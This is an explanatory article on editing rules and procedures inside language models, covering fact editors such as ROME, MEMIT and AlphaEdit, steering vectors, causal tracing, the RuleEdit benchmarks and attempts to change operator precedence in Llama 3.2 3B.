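# Editing learned procedures and rules inside AI models

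## How does changing a rule differ from changing a fact?

Model editing means changing what a trained AI model does by altering its internals directly instead of retraining it on a large body of new data. Most of the work so far has dealt with facts. A researcher takes a fact that a language model gets right, such as the capital of France, and adjusts some of the model's internal numbers until it gives a different answer. But models also learn procedures in training, such as multiplying before adding, matching a verb to its subject, and accepting some conclusions from a set of premises while rejecting others. These procedures are stored somewhere in the same numbers as the facts. Rule editing is the attempt to change such a procedure for every input it handles, including inputs not used to make the edit.

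### The parts of a model

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as small pieces, called tokens, through a stack of layers. A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, which then stay fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights for each text it processes.

For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its output to this vector (Barry, 2026, *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*). In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the vector has 1,024 entries. A layer makes two such additions. Its *attention* part brings in information from other tokens, so the model's computation at the end of "3 + 4 × 5" can depend on the earlier + and × signs. Its *MLP* (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part works on each token's vector separately. In this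 model, it expands the vector to 3,584 numbers, and a final matrix turns those back into 1,024.

Many fact editors change that last matrix. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) survey evidence that an MLP behaves like a memory, with one matrix detecting patterns in the input and the next holding what to add when a pattern appears. They also report a dissenting view that MLP neurons can show linguistic patterns without "storing" knowledge in any ordinary sense.

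The usual way to change a model after training is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights. It freezes the original weights and trains only a correction to some of the matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. The MLP output matrix just described has about 3.7 million weights, while the smallest possible LoRA correction to it has 4,608.

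### Facts and rules

Fact-editing methods usually represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Paris to Lyon. The edit has largely succeeded if the model then answers "Lyon" to "What is the capital of France?" and to rewordings of that question.

A rule applies to many inputs, so unlike a fact, it has no single object to swap. "Multiply before adding" is a function that sets the order of steps in any expression containing both operations. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) uses the example 3 + 4 × 5, which gives 23 under the rule and 35 when worked from left to right. Digits from 1 to 9 alone give 729 expressions of the form a + b × c, and the rule also covers infinitely many expressions that are longer or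 use larger numbers, so no finite list of answers could replace it.

In *REFORMING THE MECHANISM*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) define precisely what it means to edit a reasoning pattern in logic. They start with a template whose letters are placeholders, such as "A implies B, B implies C, therefore A implies C". Replacing the letters with real statements produces a specific problem, and two problems share a reasoning pattern exactly when they come from the same template. Editing the pattern means changing the model's answer for every such replacement, whether the statements are about medicine or triangles.

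Facts have consequences too, so the distinction between facts and rules is less sharp than this suggests. If an edit changes who the US president is, the answer to "Who is the First Lady?" should also change. Zhang and colleagues call success on such follow-on questions portability. On a set of counterfactual edits to Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, the fact editor ROME produced the new answer about 99% of the time but scored only 56% on portability. So fact editors also have a generalisation problem. But swapping Paris for Lyon still achieves something if the consequences don't follow, whereas a change to "multiply before adding" that works on only one expression has not changed the rule.

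Zhou, Ren and colleagues argue in *RuleEdit* against editing a rule as if it were a long list of separate facts, even when the list is finite. They write that case-by-case editing accumulates redundant changes, which degrade both the model's other knowledge and its general ability.

### Four different aims

Work on editing often runs together four jobs that call for different evidence.

*Removing* a rule means making the model stop following it, whatever it does instead. This is easy to do crudely. When Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set the output of the first layer's attention to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, the model failed 95.7% of the arithmetic problems it had previously answered correctly. This shows that the change broke arithmetic, but not that it removed the order of operations while leaving addition and multiplication intact.

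Replacing a rule is harder than breaking it, because the new answers have to follow the new rule, not just be wrong. A damaged model might answer 3 + 4 × 5 with 12, 40 or a word. A model that now works from left to right answers 35, and it answers 2 + 3 × 3 with 15.

*Installing* a rule gives the model a behaviour it never had. *WeightCode* (2026) gives an example using SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates short commands into sequences of actions. The network had seen "jump" only on its own, never in a longer command. The edit moved the network's internal vector for "jump" to the average of those for "walk", "look" and "run", and added a row of output weights for the new action. Changing these 257 weights raised accuracy on longer "jump" commands from 0.0% to 99.8%, and the network translated the old commands as before.

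The remaining aim is *clearing an obstacle*, where the model already has the procedure but something stops it from finishing. *Tree-Ising* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-2B scored 21.6% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, mainly because it was still reasoning on 77.9% of them when it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. When it stopped by itself, it was right 97.9% of the time. The problems on which it stopped may well be the easier ones, so it would probably be less accurate on the rest even if it could finish them. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work on the same fault in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B. By changing 0.016% of the weights, GPT-6 Astra raised the smaller model's score on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

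A control experiment is evidence against reading that jump as new mathematical skill. The same approach brought no real gain on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor and again found a large gain on the Qwen model and none on Gemma, although Claude's edits changed a different part of the network.

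Zhang and colleagues sort fact edits into erasure, modification and insertion, which match removing, replacing and installing. Their scheme has no category for clearing an obstacle, the aim most easily mistaken for installing because both raise a low score. Even the SCAN example is partly a mixture of the two, since the network could already combine commands but lacked a usable entry for one word. The term "new capability" fairly describes the change in the network's behaviour but overstates the change in its computation.

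### Activation edits and weight edits

An *activation edit* changes the numbers that a model computes during a run without changing its weights. The most common kind adds a *steering vector* to the residual stream. One usual method, which *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, is to run the model on two contrasting groups of examples, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives the direction of the edit, and a multiplier sets its strength. Once the edit is removed, the model behaves as before. A *weight edit* changes the stored parameters, so it persists in every later run.

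Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds into one formula. Much of a transformer consists of steps that multiply an incoming vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ and add a constant vector $b$. An edited step computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength of the edit. A steering vector changes only $b$, so it adds the same thing whatever the input. LoRA changes $W$, so what it adds depends on $h$.

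The difference between changing the weights $W$ and adding a fixed vector matters for rules, because an edit to a rule should affect only the inputs where the rule applies. For example, an edit to the order of operations should change how the model handles 3 + 4 × 5 but not 3 + 4 + 5. The effect of a change to $W$ can depend on the input in this way. A fixed vector is the same for every input at the point where it is added, though it may still have a selective effect because later layers can respond to it differently in different contexts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a fixed vector can change a rule.

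Xu and colleagues also found the same tradeoff for both kinds of edit in tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A stronger edit moved the text further towards the target concept but, past a narrow range, made it less coherent or less relevant to the prompt. Their targets were traits and topics, such as power-seeking, so rule edits may have the same problem, but these tests did not measure it directly.

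The choice between steering a model's activations and editing its weights is not always final. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) places prompts, activation vectors and weight changes on one continuum, from most temporary to most rigid. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses a steering vector to guide changes to individual weight components, which is possible because those components' outputs are in the same space as the vector.

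### Finding where a rule is computed

Before editing a rule, most researchers try to locate it. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues trained one on the activations at the plus and times signs to predict whether each operation comes first or second, and it was right on every test case. This is evidence that the activations encode the order of operations, but weaker evidence that the model uses that information.

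Finding out what a model uses requires intervening in it. *Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, often by setting its output to zero, and then checking what fails. The problem is that a component may serve many purposes, as the first layer's attention evidently does.

*Activation patching* is more selective, because it copies an activation from one run into another. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three runs. The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the words that name the rule, which makes the right answer less probable. The third keeps the noise but restores the activation from the first run at one layer. The more of the lost probability this recovers, the more that layer matters to the answer.

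A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. Lei and colleagues map one by estimating, for each connection, how much the right answer's score would fall if that connection alone carried the activation from a corrupted input. They average these estimates over many problems that share one reasoning pattern and keep the connections with the highest averages. The averaging makes the method suitable for rules because it reduces the influence of details specific to a single problem, such as one about aneurysms.

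### Measuring an edit

Three measures recur in this literature. *Reliability* is the share of edited examples on which the model gives the intended new answer. *Generality* is how far the edit carries over to other cases of the same rule. *Locality* is how far the edit leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged.

Fact-editing papers usually report "generalisation" instead of generality. Generalisation measures success on paraphrases, which is a much easier test, but even this can expose an edit that has only memorised its examples. For example, the editor GRACE stores replacement activations in a codebook and looks them up when a familiar input appears. When Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, it scored 94.5% on reliability and 1.2% on generalisation.

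Papers also differ in how they compute locality. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as preserved if it is the same as before the edit, whether right or wrong. Lei and colleagues define locality as keeping the answers that were correct, but in their preliminary experiments they measure only accuracy on other reasoning patterns after the edit. A model that was already bad at those patterns therefore scores low even if the edit didn't affect them. Lei and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate of a simple fine-tuning edit increased generality but reduced locality, so reporting only one of the two can hide a loss in the other.

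### Why a rule is harder to change

An edit that replaces the rule "multiply before adding" with "work from left to right" has to hold on expressions that nobody used to make the edit. Some of these expressions can't show whether the edit worked. For example, 3 × 4 + 5 is 17 under either rule.

A changed rule also has to fit with rules that nobody meant to change. Brackets still come first, so (3 + 4) × 5 stays at 35. Whoever makes the edit has to decide whether it extends to division, so that 4 + 8 ÷ 4 becomes 3. Three loose apples plus four bags of five are still 23 apples, because the order of operations is a convention for reading notation and the number of apples doesn't depend on it. An edit that changed the answer to the word problem would have damaged something else. Swapping Paris for Lyon raises far fewer such questions.

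A model can also state a rule correctly but fail to apply it. Lei and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly encodes that a brain aneurysm will show up on a scan as bleeding or swelling, but infers from the absence of bleeding that there is no aneurysm. In their tests, models were on average about 10% less accurate on logical questions than on questions that only required recalling a premise.

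Wang and colleagues test this requirement with a benchmark of 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each in three forms. One of their edits changes the geometric mean of two numbers from $\sqrt{a \times b}$ to $\sqrt{a + b}$. The edited model should write the new formula, describe it in words as the square root of the sum, and give 5 for the numbers 16 and 9. They add two measures to the standard ones: *rule understanding*, which is whether the three forms agree, and *instance portability*, which is whether the model applies the new rule correctly to numbers. A model that recites the new formula but answers 12 is still using the old formula to calculate.

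## Do methods built for editing facts work on rules?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) edits facts by changing one matrix in one layer. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, it scored 99% on new answers but 56% on their consequences. Wang and colleagues have tried it on rules, as have Zhou and colleagues. The algebra behind ROME determines which other inputs an edit can affect.

### The algebra of one edit

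Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat the output matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. The vector that enters the matrix is a *key* $k$, which for a fact encodes the subject. The vector that comes out, $v = Wk$, is the *value*, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. Put all the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and the matching values as the columns of $V$. On this view, training has chosen $W$ to make $WK$ as close as possible to $V$ in squared error, which implies

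$$W K K^T = V K^T.$$

An edit adds one new pair, $k_*$ and $v_*$. The new matrix $W'$ must satisfy $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly, while keeping the squared error on the old pairs as small as possible. Since $W$ already fits the old pairs as well as any matrix can, a change $\Delta = W' - W$ raises the old error by $\|\Delta K\|^2$. The best edit is therefore the $\Delta$ that fits the new pair with the smallest $\|\Delta K\|^2$.

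This is least squares with one linear constraint. The constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$. Subtracting the first equation, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$. Therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Requiring $W'k_* = v_*$ gives the expression for $\Lambda$. The change is a column times a row, so the edit has rank one. $C$ is, up to scale, the covariance of the keys computed without subtracting their mean, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text.

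The same formula gives the effect on any other key $k$:

$$W'k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The number $s(k)$ measures how much $k$ overlaps with the edited key. It is 1 for $k_*$ itself and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect.

A case with two dimensions makes this concrete. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially maps to itself, and let the edit send $k_* = (1, 0)$ to $v_* = (0, 1)$. The new matrix is

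$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key and still maps to (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 times the vector (−1, 1), to (0, 1.4).

The covariance changes these amounts. Suppose ordinary text tends to activate both directions together, so $C$ has ones on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The key (0.6, 0.8) is now typical of the text whose outputs should stay the same. Its overlap falls to 0.2, and it maps to (0.4, 1). The less typical key (0, 1), which the edit previously left unchanged, now maps to (0.5, 0.5).

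A small overlap between keys usually helps when editing a fact, because an edit about France should not change facts about Spain. A rule edit also has to change other cases of the rule, but the derivation has no term for those changes and treats them as damage, as it does any change to another key.

A second problem would remain even with more overlap. Suppose someone used ROME to make a model answer 35 to 3 + 4 × 5, hoping to teach it to calculate from left to right. The model should then answer 54 to 2 + 7 × 6. But the overlap only determines how much of one fixed vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, the edited matrix adds. If that vector simply steers the model towards answering 35, a large overlap pushes its answer to the second expression towards 35 too. The edit would generalise correctly only if the vector happened to encode the order of the steps and later layers still did the calculation.

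### Choosing the key and the value

To decide where to edit the model, Meng and colleagues use *causal tracing*, the three-run form of activation patching that Wang and colleagues later borrowed for rules. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to "Space Needle" and try to recover the probability of "Seattle". Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the effect of restoring MLP contributions peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

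ROME edits a middle-layer MLP and takes its key from the last token of the subject. It averages the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. With the weights frozen, it then uses gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model give the new object. A penalty in this search discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a". A closed-form update then changes the MLP's weight matrix so that the key produces this vector.

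This recipe works on paraphrases because differently worded questions about the Space Needle produce a similar key at the word "Needle", so each one retrieves the new value. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, to test such edits. On it, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new object to the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, whose object should not have changed, it preferred the old object 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original wording, but its score on neighbours fell to 40.4%.

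An expression such as 2 + 7 × 6 contains no name that ROME could use as a subject, but "geometric mean" can serve as one. That phrase appears whether a question asks for the formula or for a calculation, so a benchmark of named rules is a relatively favourable test for ROME. Even with facts, ROME's edits work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. They also say they had not investigated logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, though researchers have since tried ROME on patterns of logical inference.

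### Many edits, and protected directions

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. It replaces the exact constraint with a compromise between old and new pairs. With the new keys as the columns of $K_1$, the new values as the columns of $V_1$, and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the gap between what the matrix gives and what it should give, the change is

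$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

$C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect them. In the toy case, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT would move (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 takes a sixth of the required change. The method then recomputes the activations, layer 4 takes a fifth of what is left, and so on until layer 8 takes the remainder. After 10,000 such edits, GPT-J gave the right new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% of the time on paraphrased prompts. ROME, which has to make the same edits one after another, reached 21.0%. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent the family of methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

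Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the compromise with a stricter form of protection. They look for directions in key space that stored knowledge does not use, known as the *null space* of the stored keys. A projection matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an edit that reads from those directions. If $K_0$ holds the stored keys, then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0.$$

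So the edit cannot change the matrix's output for any stored key. In practice, Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^T$ is below 0.01, because real keys have a small component in almost every direction.

After 2,000 sequential edits on Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the new facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. On neighbouring subjects it scored 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, to within the threshold, and evidently did not protect all the neighbours.

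The toy case has no unused direction, so AlphaEdit would change nothing there. A rule that a model uses all the time could cause a milder version of this problem, because if the protected sample contains ordinary cases of the rule, the projection protects the old rule on those cases. A sample of Wikipedia facts probably contains little arithmetic, so it is hard to guess how much this would matter for the order of operations.

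### Trying the fact editors on rules

Zhou and colleagues tested fact editors on legal, medical and historical rules. One rule sets the penalty for driving with a breath alcohol concentration between 0.20% and 0.80%, and a test case is a driver who tests at 0.56%. After 100 edits to Llama 2 7B, ROME, LoRA and MEND (which trains a second network to predict weight changes) all had F1 scores below 15%. F1 measures word overlap with the right answer.

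That poor result doesn't show what is hard about rules in particular, because ROME handles one edit at a time and also breaks down after thousands of successive edits to facts. When Zhou and colleagues edited individual cases one after another, ROME's success rate fell from 93.3% to 6.4%, and the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell to zero. Their own method leaves the model's weights unchanged. An auxiliary network compresses each new rule into a set of vectors, and the model's attention layers use the relevant vectors along with the question. This improved portability by 28.1% over the best other method on their mixed set of rules.

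RuleEdit is also the name of a separate benchmark of 80 geometry rules by Jizhi Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026). They devised the format of formula, description and worked instance, and found that existing editing methods did poorly at carrying a change across all three. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues extended this set to RuleEdit-200, the benchmark with the altered geometric mean, $\sqrt{a+b}$. Another of their edits alters the law of refraction, $n_1 \sin\theta_1 = n_2 \sin\theta_2$, by subtracting the sine from $n$ on each side instead of multiplying the two. Google's Gemini wrote the test items from a template, one annotator checked them, and DeepSeek-V3.2 graded the edited models' answers.

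Before editing, Wang and colleagues traced the original rules in four models. In GPT-J, restoring MLP states recovered formulas and descriptions best at layers 2 to 4, and worked instances best at layers 13 to 15. Two Qwen models showed nearly the same split, at layers 3 to 5 and 12 to 14. In Llama 3 8B the two ranges were closer together, at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16. A plausible reading is that early layers recall what the rule says and middle layers help to apply it.

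These traces are limited evidence. The 1,000 examples of each form are 200 examples repeated five times, so they are less varied than 1,000 distinct examples would be. Meng and colleagues traced only facts that their model already knew. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter, and at least one of their models could not reliably apply the rules. When prompted for the geometric mean of 12 and 13, the unedited GPT-J multiplied them to get 156 and put the result between 12 and 13, but did not give the correct answer, 12.49. Tracing an answer that a model seldom gives may reveal little about how the model calculates.

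Wang and colleagues based their method, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), on the traces. It uses MEMIT's technique to make one shared update to the early layers for the formula and the description, then a separate update to the middle layers for the worked instance. The table compares DMLE with ordinary MEMIT and with stating the new rule in the prompt. All scores are percentages, and Wang and colleagues report no locality score for prompting because it changes no weights.

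| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | MEMIT | 88.9 | 41.8 | 44.8 | 23.1 | 11.3 |
| | Prompt | 67.0 | 51.2 | – | 30.9 | 18.9 |
| | DMLE | 95.0 | 58.2 | 46.8 | 59.2 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 97.2 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| | Prompt | 92.6 | 66.7 | – | 52.8 | 27.2 |
| | DMLE | 96.5 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 63.5 | 85.5 |
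| Qwen2-7B | MEMIT | 97.8 | 51.7 | 46.3 | 39.9 | 19.6 |
| | Prompt | 93.2 | 63.2 | – | 50.6 | 29.1 |
| | DMLE | 98.2 | 63.3 | 52.1 | 64.6 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 53.5 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| | Prompt | 95.2 | 65.2 | – | 38.6 | 28.0 |
| | DMLE | 54.2 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

In the last column, DMLE scores at least four times as high as MEMIT on three of the models. For applying the new rule to numbers, DMLE has a smaller lead over a sentence in the prompt, at 11 to 14 points on the two Qwen models and under 3 points on Llama 3 8B.

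DMLE's success depends heavily on the model. It is consistently weakest on Llama 3 8B, where it produced the intended new answer only 54% of the time, even on the wording used for the edit. Wang and colleagues suggest that DMLE inherits this weakness from MEMIT, which did no better. Fang and colleagues' results on facts fit that explanation. After 2,000 edits, MEMIT still scored 98.6% on GPT-J but only 65.7% on Llama 3 8B. The problem may therefore lie more in using MEMIT on this model than in editing rules.

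Locality is low in every case. DMLE preserved the expected behaviour on about half of the unrelated prompts for three models and about a third for Llama 3 8B. In one example, Wang and colleagues edited the geometric mean formula in GPT-J, then asked for the arithmetic mean formula. The answer began "The geometric mean of a and b is". The two prompts are almost identical, so this illustrates the overlap problem. An edited GPT-J still gave the area of a circle correctly. Wang and colleagues don't report how the unedited models score on the same prompts, so part of the shortfall may predate the edits. But on GPT-J, ROME scored 17.3% and MEMIT scored 44.8%, so at least some of it must come from editing.

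### What the layers contribute

Wang and colleagues attribute DMLE's success to editing each form of the rule in the layers where that form peaks. The comparison with MEMIT cannot establish this, because the methods also differ in how many forms they edit at once. DMLE edited the formula, the description and the instance together, while MEMIT edited them in separate trials, and its score is the average. Rule understanding depends on all three forms, so a model given only one was likely to do badly whichever layers were edited.

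An ablation on two of the models separates the effects of the two changes. Some versions edit all three forms but, like earlier fact editors, change only one fixed block of layers.

| Edit | Qwen2-7B: portability | Qwen2-7B: understanding | Llama 3 8B: portability | Llama 3 8B: understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form per trial | 39.9 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| All forms, separate updates, fixed layers | 50.6 | 82.5 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
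| All forms, one joint update, fixed layers | 51.4 | 84.3 | 37.3 | 43.0 |
| All forms, separate updates, early and middle layers | 63.9 | 84.9 | 40.4 | 44.3 |
| DMLE | 64.6 | 87.6 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

On Qwen2-7B, DMLE improves rule understanding by 68 points, and 63 of those points come from editing all three forms of the rule, without any special choice of layers. Most of the gain therefore comes from including more information in the edit. Llama 3 8B shows the same pattern at a lower level.

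The choice of layers does seem to matter for instance portability. Editing the early and middle layers instead of the fixed block raised Qwen2-7B's score by 13 points, compared with 11 points from adding the other forms. The change of layers raised Llama 3 8B's score by only 5 points. DMLE's other feature, the shared update for formulas and descriptions, added less than a point on either model.

Even the 13-point advantage has more than one possible explanation. The winning version edits two groups of layers while the fixed version edits one, so the gain may come from editing more layers. The ablation doesn't include a better control, which would edit both groups but swap their contents, putting instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones. If the traces are a good guide, that version should do clearly worse.

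### A rule, or three associations?

A model could score well on rule understanding by learning a new formula, a new sentence and a new sum without connecting them. Instance portability is the measure that could rule this out, but only if the test uses numbers that were not in the edit.

For the geometric mean, the edit contains the instance $\sqrt{16+9} = 5$, and the paraphrase test repeats 16 and 9. The portability test switches to 12 and 13, which also add up to 25, so the right answer is again 5. A model that had only learned to answer 5 to any question about geometric means would pass.

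GPT-J's full response is somewhat better evidence than its final answer. The model put the new numbers into the new formula, added them to get 25, and took the square root. The edit had not supplied the step "12 + 13", so the model did more than recite the stored instance. But the question included an instruction to substitute the numbers into the formula, and once the formula is written out, the model can finish with ordinary arithmetic. Numbers such as 7 and 29, for which the answer is 6 rather than 5, would have made a cleaner test.

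The refraction example suggests the same thing. With $n_1 = 1.5$, $\sin\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $n_2 = 1.2$, the edited GPT-J gave 0.2 for $\sin\theta_2$, which is right under the altered law. The real law gives 0.625. Wang and colleagues don't print the worked instance they used for this edit, so its answer may also have been 0.2. They also don't say that the benchmark's portability tests always use new numbers and new answers.

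Taking the scores at face value, the three better models applied the new rule correctly in 59% to 65% of tests after editing with DMLE. An edit that affected only its own wording would score lower, unless the test answers often match the edited ones. Still, the scores are too low to count as replacing the rule. Qwen2-7B scored 87.6% on understanding and 64.6% on portability, a gap one would expect if the edit had installed three associations and the model could sometimes use the formula to work out a fourth.

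### Does finding a rule show where to edit it?

DMLE assumes that the layers where tracing finds a rule are the best ones to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it did not hold.

Hase and colleagues traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew to find where the model stored it. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but many of the facts appeared to be stored elsewhere, some as late as layers 16 to 20. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well for facts with stronger traces there (a correlation of −0.13), the opposite of what we would expect if tracing were a good guide to where to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the trace for each fact raised that to 94.8%.

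They also varied the task, in case tracing was better suited to erasing or strengthening a fact. The relationship was closest in an artificial task that resembled tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, the traces explained only about 3% more of the variance. The relationship may be weak because information builds up gradually in the residual stream, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers add. ROME's average score for writing a new fact was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last.

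This result only partly undermines DMLE. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, which agrees with the gain from using middle layers for worked instances, but that tracing a particular fact did not help with the choice. Wang and colleagues chose their layers using averages over all the rules in a model, which can mislead. In the original ROME paper, too, the layers with the strongest average traces were roughly those where edits generalised best, but the link disappeared when Hase and colleagues looked at individual facts. The published averages can't show whether the same would happen with rules. Checking would mean tracing each of the 200 rules and testing whether the peak of its trace predicts the best layer to edit.

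Hase and colleagues also caution that they studied only short factual prompts and other forms of knowledge may behave differently. Applying a formula to numbers takes several steps, so where a formula is stored may matter more than where a simple association is stored. The 13-point gain fits that idea, but it is one comparison, and the gain on the other model was less than half as large.

### When a fact changes and the rules stay

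The reverse problem is whether a model applies its existing rules to an edited fact. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) built an automatic test for this. They collected facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, about the people and places in existing editing datasets. A program called AMIE3 found regularities in these facts, and a language model turned the regularities into questions. In their main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the model is then asked her husband's nationality.

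With ROME on GPT-2 medium, the F1 score was 16.4% on the edited facts and 8.7% on their consequences. The gap was largest for constrained fine-tuning on GPT-2 large, which scored 24.6% on the edited facts and 0.5% on their consequences. The abstract reports this as up to 24%.

Low scores on consequences fit the algebra of ROME, since attaching a new value to one subject need not change answers about another. But this benchmark is weak evidence for that explanation, because the direct scores are so low that most of the edits barely registered by this measure, and a model that hasn't learned a fact can hardly draw conclusions from it. A third editor, Knowledge Neurons, showed the opposite pattern on GPT-2 XL, scoring 1.3% on the edited facts and 14.3% on their supposed consequences. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this as a sign that Knowledge Neurons generalises well. It seems likelier that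 the model could answer many of the follow-on questions without the edit, such as their sample question about Carl Sagan's occupation.

Some of the "logical rules" are also not rules a model should follow, because AMIE3 simply finds patterns that often hold in a database. For example, spouses often share a nationality, but a British man does not become Australian when his wife does. An editing method that left him British would lose marks for a sensible answer.

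*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the propagation problem by also editing the consequences of a changed fact. The system extracts logical patterns from a knowledge base, combines them with the language model's own reasoning to work out what else should change, and updates the related facts in a chain. This is reasonable when an edited fact has a few consequences, but no chain of separate edits could cover every case of a rule such as "multiply before adding".

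## Can the order of arithmetic operations be changed inside a model?

In October 2025, Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.2 3B add before multiplying. They exchanged parts of the vectors for the plus and times signs while the model ran, without changing its weights. On some expressions, the model then gave the answer you get by adding first. It is less clear whether this changed the model's rule for the order of operations, or whether the model has a single such rule.

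### Signs of an order

The expressions contain three digits from 1 to 9, one operator that is either + or −, and one that is either × or ÷. Either operator can come first, and brackets can go around the left pair, the right pair or neither, which gives six forms for each combination. Every step had to give a positive whole number, which left 8,547 expressions. The model answered 4,401 of these correctly (51%), and the analysis covers only those. So either this model applies the order of operations unreliably, or it often gets the order right and then miscalculates.

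Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues used the *logit lens* to see what the model computes on the way to an answer. A model turns its final residual vector into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion at earlier layers. For 2 + 3 × 3, it might show 9 before the final 11. The intermediate result became the top token in 63.6% of the expressions, always straight after an MLP between layers 16 and 27. This is decent evidence that the model often works in steps. It would be stronger if they had also reported how often 5 (the result of 2 + 3) shows up. If 5 shows up as often as 9, the model may compute both and choose between them later.

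They also trained a linear probe to predict the intermediate result, and it did well from just after layer 0. But for random digits $b$ and $c$ from 1 to 9, a weighted sum of the two already explains 88% of the variation in $b \times c$, so the probe may be doing much of the arithmetic itself.

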